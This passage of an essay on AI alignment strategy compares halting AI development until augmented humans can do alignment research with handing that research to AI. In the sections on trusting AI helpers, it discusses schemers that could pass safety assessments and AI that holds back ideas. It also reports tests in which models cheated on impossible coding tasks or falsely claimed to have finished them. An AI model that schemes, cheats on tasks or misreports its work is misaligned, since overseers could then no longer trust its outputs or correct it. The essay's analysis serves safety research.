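$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{n}$$

This is about 1% a year for 10,000 people and 63% for a million. Halving each person's chance would only reduce the 63% to 39%, so a modest moral improvement wouldn't make a million such people safe.

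Persson and Savulescu also claim that harming people is easier than helping them. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they point out that most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but may never have a chance to save as many. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if somebody removes one card.

The philosopher John Harris disagrees with most of this. His paper *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010) describes a passenger who overpowered a bomber on a flight carrying 290 people, and vaccination programmes that have saved millions. Harris thinks that incompetence may be as dangerous as malice, and that cleverer people would be less incompetent. He argues that if cognitive enhancement were delayed until moral enhancement was ready, people would die whom faster research could have saved. He also says a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible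 would take away the freedom that gives good conduct its value.

Persson and Savulescu reply that they never recommended such a delay. They want both cognitive and moral enhancement, partly because scientists may need greater cognitive ability to discover how to enhance people morally. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, make a similar point against the 2008 argument, which they think would hold back the research it calls for. Persson and Savulescu also say that a morally enhanced person would act for the same reasons as a good person today and would be no less free.

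Their best point is that knowing what is right doesn't make people do it. They identify altruism and a sense of justice as the central moral dispositions, and see no reason to expect a higher IQ to strengthen either. Adam Carter and Emma Gordon argue in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that the two kinds of enhancement can't be neatly separated, because thinking well requires certain moral goods. That might be true of honesty, since people who lie to themselves reason badly, but it seems less true of kindness.

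Harris's point about incompetence is especially important for AI because even a perfectly altruistic engineer could build an unaligned AI by mistake. Most arguments for a long alignment gap concern such mistakes. Malice and selfishness matter more once people can build an obedient AI, because the danger then comes from what its owners tell it to do. Better motives might also make companies more willing to slow down together.

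Nobody yet knows how to give people better motives, or exactly what those motives would be. Sparrow argues in *Better Living Through Chemistry* that calling a drug a moral enhancement assumes a contested theory of what it means to act morally, and that by the same standard alcohol and ecstasy can make people more moral. Persson and Savulescu concede that effective techniques for moral enhancement are a long way off. Parents might one day select embryos for personality as well as intelligence, but the commenter who doubted that geniuses make AI safer sees no reason for parents to choose truth-seeking children more often than ambitious ones.

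### The augmented people themselves

Augmentation might also change people's characters directly. In a 2008 chapter on AI risk, Yudkowsky warned that the human brain evolved to work within narrow limits, and that just changing the balance of its chemical signals can trigger schizophrenia. He thought the danger of insanity grew as changes took someone further from the brain's natural design. He asked how much damage an evil augmented person could do, and suggested that one might be creative enough to build a self-improving AI. According to Benson-Tilsen, Yudkowsky has since come to see augmentation as a main way out of the danger from AI, provided people first manage to delay AI.

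This worry matters more for some methods than for others. Choosing the best of ten embryos produces a child the same parents might have had anyway. Raising an average child's expected IQ to 150 would give the child a level of intelligence that some living people have. But if that took a polygenic score ten standard deviations above average, the child would have a combination of genes far outside anything doctors have seen. Raising a future Nobel Prize winner's intelligence beyond the human range would be riskier still, because nobody knows what a healthy mind of that kind would be like.

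The first augmented people might also be unusual for reasons unrelated to their genes. As *HIA and X-risk part 2* points out, parents who use a controversial technology early may be more confident than most, more hostile to regulation, and more willing to enlist their children in a cause. Countries that defied international pressure by allowing augmentation might defy rules on AI too, and a government that forced augmentation on people might also force them to work on AI. If augmented children were persecuted, some might grow up with little loyalty to society.

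Even children from ordinary families could become overconfident if they were always smarter than everyone around them. They might be too sure that they could handle AI safely or judge when breaking a rule was justified, and other people might trust them too much. If they formed a close community, they could all make the same mistake, and people outside it might be unable to explain the mistake to them.

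Dai raised the same problem about Yudkowsky's plan, asking how anyone would catch the mistakes of a team's only philosopher. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, he notes that cryptographers have published proofs that a system was secure, and others have found years later that the proof relied on a false assumption. This happened even though the field publishes openly and has many experts with good reason to look for errors. He would want thousands of first-rate researchers to examine a design for aligned AI over years or decades. A few dozen augmented people working in secret couldn't check a design that thoroughly, but perhaps many thousands could if they had grown up in different countries and had no particular reason to agree with one another.

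## Pausing AI for augmented researchers, or using AI to do the alignment research

Thousands of augmented researchers would be too late to check a design for aligned AI if somebody built an unaligned AI before they finished school. Eliezer Yudkowsky now wants governments to halt AI development until such people exist and have done the alignment research. The leading AI companies instead want AI systems to do much of this research, starting with the systems they already have.

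### How Yudkowsky's view changed

Early in his career, Yudkowsky considered working on augmentation but chose AI. He explained in his 2008 chapter on AI risk that he hadn't expected augmentation to take people beyond the human range soon enough to matter. He thought researchers would have to work around poor designs left by natural selection, regulators might forbid experiments on people, and even geniuses take years to learn their subject.

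He also rejected leaving Friendly AI to augmented people. Waiting for them would do no harm if AI turned out to be much harder than augmentation, but "the wait could be fatal" if AI turned out to be easier. He wasn't certain of this, and said he might switch jobs if someone found a method of augmentation that was easier and safer than AI and powerful enough to make a difference.

In 2008 he hardly considered halting AI. He thought a small group could speed up a good technology by itself, but that stopping a bad one usually required everyone to agree, which he called impossible.

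By 2022 he had lost hope that people would align AI in time. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes his April Fool's Day post that year as only ostensibly a joke. In it, he wrote that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". He later told other researchers on LessWrong that his message to humanity was "back off and augment". He no longer believed that experiments on weak, safe systems or theories worked out on paper would be enough.

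Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out the proposal in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. They don't expect augmentation to win a race against AI, and they write that it is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032. Even greatly augmented researchers, they write, would probably need years or decades to align a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human).

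Yudkowsky has barely changed his mind about timing, but he has lost confidence that people of present ability could do the work at all. In 2008 he could still say that engineers would be able to design an AI with safety margins that the brain lacks, but companies now train networks that nobody fully understands. Once he thought that working directly on aligned AI would fail, he considered a halt worth attempting, however unlikely it was.

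### What the halt would have to achieve

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to shut down frontier AI development. Scientists would then slowly raise the intelligence of visibly altruistic people to a step or two beyond that of Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. These people would work in a carefully designed institution and build a superintelligence they understood, instead of training one they didn't understand. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the most promising of several plans for after a shutdown, but say it is very uncertain whether it would work. They also say that people who dislike augmentation can still support the shutdown.

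The plan depends on a halt lasting for decades. Strongly augmented people probably couldn't start research before the 2050s, and if they then needed another ten or fifteen years, the halt would have to last about 40. If it has a constant chance $h$ of collapsing each year, the chance that it lasts that long is

$$(1-h)^{40}$$

The chance of success is 67% if the yearly risk of collapse, $h$, is 1%, 45% if $h$ is 2% and 13% if $h$ is 5%. For an 80% chance of success, $h$ would have to be below about 0.6%.

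A failed attempt to halt AI development could be worse than no attempt. *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire* gives three reasons (IABIED is Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). A secret lab might win the race instead of a company with better safety practices. Companies that expected a ban might rush to finish before it took effect. And a ban on publishing AI research could stop safety researchers from sharing results, since much of their work also helps make AI more capable.

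A defender of the plan replied that secret projects are more likely without a ban, because nobody is looking for them. A good ban would also leave secret projects with fewer chips and researchers, though the defender conceded that a bad ban might improve their chances of winning. Fear of a ban could make companies more responsible as well as more reckless. As for safety research, scientists already do a lot of classified work, and governments could treat the dangerous parts of AI research the same way.

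The danger from secret projects matters less if the current leaders are nearly as dangerous. Suppose that AI from a leading company would carry a 60% risk of catastrophe and AI from a secret laboratory 90%. If a ban either stops everyone or lets the secret laboratory build the AI first, it reduces the risk when its chance of stopping everyone is above one in three. With risks of 95% and 99%, a chance above about 4% would be enough. This helps explain why Yudkowsky, who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain, worries less about a ban backfiring than someone who puts the risk at 50%.

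In the same discussion, the essay's writer and the defender traced much of their disagreement to the resources needed to build a superintelligence. If it takes enormous data centres, inspectors can find them. If a small group could do it with ordinary hardware and freely available models, a ban would do little to stop people willing to break it.

Governments might cheat too. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* considers a country that breaks an agreement to slow AI while it still has the data centres to develop AI very quickly. Other countries might have only days to respond. The cheating country could have secretly disabled the shutdown mechanisms on its chips, and could send troops to protect its data centres. One suggested remedy is to forbid each country from having any military presence near its own data centres or in the countries that host them. Few governments would accept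 that easily, which suggests that a lasting halt would have to limit the number of chips as well as how they are used.

### What the augmented people would have to achieve

Strong augmentation doesn't exist yet, and halting AI development wouldn't remove the obstacles Yudkowsky listed in 2008. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI built specifically for biotechnology might speed up the research. Some readers wondered why they say little about connecting brains to computers, which might be faster than the genetic methods they discuss. One answer was that genetic methods could add a few standard deviations of intelligence before anyone fully understood how they worked, while more radical changes would risk altering people's values.

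Even if augmentation works, nobody can say how augmented people would solve alignment. When another researcher asked Yudkowsky how they would, he answered that they could do it however they liked, and that a group that still needed his hints "should wait and augment harder".

Yudkowsky and Soares are more specific about the quality these people would need. They hope augmented researchers could tell real knowledge from a feeling of being close to a solution, so that whenever they expected a design to work, it would. Alchemists, who sincerely thought they were close to turning lead into gold, couldn't tell the difference. Yudkowsky and Soares's model is Einstein, who reached general relativity from a few slight clues.

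Even Einstein published a version of general relativity with the wrong equations in 1913 and defended it for about two years, and he spent much of his last three decades on a unified theory that never worked. Someone a step or two beyond Einstein might be right far more often, but the plan depends on them knowing when they are wrong, and it is uncertain whether intelligence brings that judgement.

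Augmented people might also build unaligned AI themselves, or help someone else do so. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humans come "pre-aligned", because the cleverest people have the same basic social motives as everyone else. They accept that it is reasonable to worry about a power grab, but think that good institutions and choosing people carefully could prevent one. Those safeguards cover the official team, but not outsiders who get the same treatment and think the halt is a mistake. Such people could need far less hardware than today's companies to get around the halt.

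Benson-Tilsen answers that if society leads so many clever people to work on dangerous AI, that is a serious problem in itself, which smarter people could help to solve. But they would have to solve it before too many of them joined the AI companies.

### Handing the research to AI

In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Carlsmith suggests aiming first for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product, a term he takes from Jan Leike), which is AI that can safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that how hard it would be for humans alone to align a superintelligence is therefore the wrong question. He reasons that the MVP can't be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, so if humans could build an aligned superintelligence directly, they could also build the MVP first and use it to speed up the rest. Humans might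 also be able to build the MVP even if they could never align a superintelligence alone.

The main attraction of using AI to do alignment research is speed. If AI does most of the work of making AI more capable while a few thousand people do the safety work, safety will fall further behind every month. Automated researchers could work as fast as the systems they were trying to make safe.

Companies have already started automating AI research. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By March 2028, OpenAI wants a system that could choose its own questions and run experiments with less supervision. Fortune (2026) reports that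 some people hope AI that builds better AI will also find a breakthrough in alignment, but many safety experts fear the process.

Anthropic gives a more modest reason for using AI to do alignment research. If AI can do the well-specified work, people can spend more time on vaguer and riskier ideas, which need human judgement more.

People outside these companies can help too. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, recommend collecting good examples of safety research for AI to learn from, devising ways to grade such research, and persuading companies to set aside computing power for it. They expect this to bring some useful tools forward by only weeks or months. But when AI is improving quickly, a few months could determine whether AI learns to do safety research before it learns to do dangerous things. A group can also start this work on its own, whereas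 a halt requires many governments to agree.

### Whether people could trust the helper

Using AI to do the alignment research seems circular. People want AI to solve alignment because they can't solve it themselves, but they can't rely on its answer unless it is already aligned. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI clever enough to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would be clever enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could tell whether its proposals were safe.

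One reply is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. It may take days to find the combination of a safe, but only seconds to try one. If alignment research were like this, people could use work from an AI they didn't trust.

Carlsmith thinks some alignment research is easier to check than the rest, and compares three kinds. In the easiest kind, people only have to see whether a number, such as the share of questions a model answers honestly, went up. Ordinary science is harder to judge, but experiments and mathematics usually expose mistakes in the end. Conceptual research can't be checked in either way, so people can only think about whether it is right, as they do in philosophy. Carlsmith wants AI to do a huge amount of the experimental work first, including research on how to detect deception and how to judge AI's arguments. People could then use the results to decide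 how far to trust AI with conceptual questions.

They could also judge the AI doing the research. Knowing about a source helps in judging what it produces: a detective may believe a suspect's alibi partly because it is too detailed for an ordinary person to have invented, though a superintelligence could invent one. Tests and tools that inspect a model's internal activity might show whether it is trying to help, even when its work is hard to judge. If people can't rule out that it is secretly working against them, they have to rely entirely on checking its output, and it might still hold back its best ideas. Carlsmith says that using such a system "should scare us", and would prefer to slow AI development if it came to that.

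Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that using AI to do alignment research could fail even if the AI isn't working against anyone. They imagine a series of AI agents, each helping to assess the safety of the next. People can't safely test whether a powerful agent would cause a disaster, so the assessment has to rest on indirect evidence, and people are bad at supervising judgments about how much that evidence shows.

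AI's mistakes may also be harder to notice than human ones. Training rewards work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones people miss. Some will be mistakes no human would make, such as naming a test for scheming "scheming_test.py", which lets the model know it is being tested. Reviewers will also have far more work to check.

Combining the evidence is a separate problem, because papers by copies of the same AI are likely to share assumptions. Suppose an agent has an even chance of being a schemer. Ten papers test it, and each would certainly clear a safe agent but has a 50% chance of clearing a schemer. If all ten clear it and their errors are independent, the chance that it is a schemer falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten papers rely on the same false theory and would clear any agent. A schemer would then have about a 10.1%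 chance of passing all ten, so the chance that the agent is a schemer is

$$\frac{0.101}{1 + 0.101} \approx 9\%$$

which is over 90 times as high, although nobody made a mistake in any of the calculations. More papers of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

Human researchers share assumptions too, and other sciences have recovered from worse mistakes. In most of those sciences, later experiments expose the error, but Bowkis and colleagues worry that in alignment, people might discover it only after deploying the agent.

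Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that companies have a financial reason to solve these difficulties, because they face the same ones when they use AI to make AI more capable. But a company can retry a failed training run, whereas it may not get another chance if it relies on a faulty safety assessment.

### What AI researchers could do by late 2026

AI is now extremely good at problems whose answers a computer can check. In 2024, AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It wrote its proofs for Lean, a program that checks every step. A year later, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the contest's gold-medal standard.

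Mathematicians can accept an AI's proof without trusting the AI's motives if Lean has checked it. But Lean can only confirm that a proof establishes the statement it was given, and nobody has written a statement whose proof would show that an AI is safe.

Experiments on AI itself fall somewhere in between. Anthropic has built teams of AI systems that propose their own research ideas, run experiments, analyse the results and share their findings and code. But the same skill would also help a company make AI more capable.

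Anthropic published the most relevant test of such a team in April 2026. A weak model taught a stronger one, which imitates the position of people who have to supervise an AI cleverer than themselves. The researchers measured the share of the gap that the student recovered,

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{student's full ability} - \text{teacher's score}}$$

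If the teacher scored 60 and the student was capable of 80, a student that reached 70 would have a "performance gap recovered" (PGR) of 0.5. Two human researchers spent seven days improving earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in another five days. The copies did 800 hours of research in total, at a cost of about $22 an hour.

The comparison somewhat favors the AI, because two people working eight hours a day for a week put in only 112 hours, and the copies of Claude had a clear score to improve. The result also didn't carry over to production, according to The Decoder. Promising research often fails this way, but the failure is a particular warning about this kind of research, because the score had nearly reached its maximum without producing a method that worked for the company in practice.

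METR has found that AI does worse when people judge the whole piece of work. Language models also tend to favour their own writing when grading, which counts against any plan to have AI review research done by AI.

Honesty is another weakness. Bowkis and colleagues mention convincing but false mathematical proofs and AI that oversells unfinished work, and say this behaviour appears to get worse on harder tasks. They cite companies' own tests from spring 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task 29% of the time. People can easily catch this when they already know the task is impossible, but in alignment research they often wouldn't know.

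### Which kind of problem alignment is

Alignment research includes both checkable and open-ended problems. Reducing a known fault such as flattery is mostly checkable, and AI is already good at it. The most important problem is deciding whether a hundred such results show that a much more capable system would be safe, and that is open-ended. Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

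The size of the open-ended part matters because it limits how much AI can speed up the whole. Suppose that AI does checkable work a hundred times as fast as people, that 90% of AI development is checkable, and that only 70% of alignment research is. Alignment then goes

$$\frac{1}{0.3 + 0.7/100} \approx 3.3$$

times as fast, while AI development goes about 9.2 times as fast. In the race model, which starts with 20 years of work on general AI and 30 on alignment, general AI now arrives after 2.2 years and alignment after 9.2. The shortfall drops from ten years to seven. If AI could also take over half of the open-ended alignment work, the shortfall would be less than three years.

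So AI research assistants could make a halt much shorter without removing the need for one. Carlsmith also thinks slowing AI development would remain extremely important even after companies automated alignment research, because rushing that research would be very dangerous.

### The two plans compared

| | Halt and augment | AI does the research |
|---|---|---|
| When the extra researchers start | Probably the 2050s | Some have started |
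| Adding more of them | Takes decades | Takes more computing power |
| Agreement needed | Nearly every country able to build advanced AI | None to start, but probably some to slow down |
| What people can undo | The halt, perhaps too easily | Any system that can't yet resist correction |
| If the helpers fall short | AI stays unbuilt while the halt lasts | People may deploy an unsafe AI they believe is safe |

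Using AI for alignment research would be so much faster that it would be the obvious choice if people could check the AI's work. But failure would be easier to notice if governments halted AI development and augmented researchers instead. If augmentation didn't work, there would be no brilliant researchers, and governments could try something else as long as the halt held. People would go decades without the medicines and other benefits that advanced AI might have brought. If the halt collapsed, developers would again be racing to build advanced AI, perhaps with a less careful one in the lead.

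The AI plan can also fail visibly. If researchers found no solution and knew it, they could still ask for a halt, and their failed attempts would be evidence that it was needed. The plan would fail dangerously if a wrong answer convinced everyone.

Augmentation doesn't fully remove that danger, because ordinary people would struggle to check the work of much smarter people. Some critics have told Yudkowsky that his plan is the AI companies' plan with people in place of AI, and that it is worse because developers can test and control AI in ways that would be unethical with people. The usual reply is that augmented people would start with human motives, whereas a trained model might behave well for reasons unrelated to caring about anyone. This is an advantage, but it protects against betrayal better than against honest mistakes.

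The two plans compete less at the start than later. Governments could negotiate a halt while existing AI worked on checkable safety problems and on the biology of augmentation. Researchers could also soon find out how far to trust AI with the rest. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving AI the notes from research projects that finished after its training data ended, and checking whether it reaches the conclusions that turned out to be right. They also suggest having non-experts supervise AI on problems that only experts can judge, then asking the experts to count the mistakes the non-experts missed.
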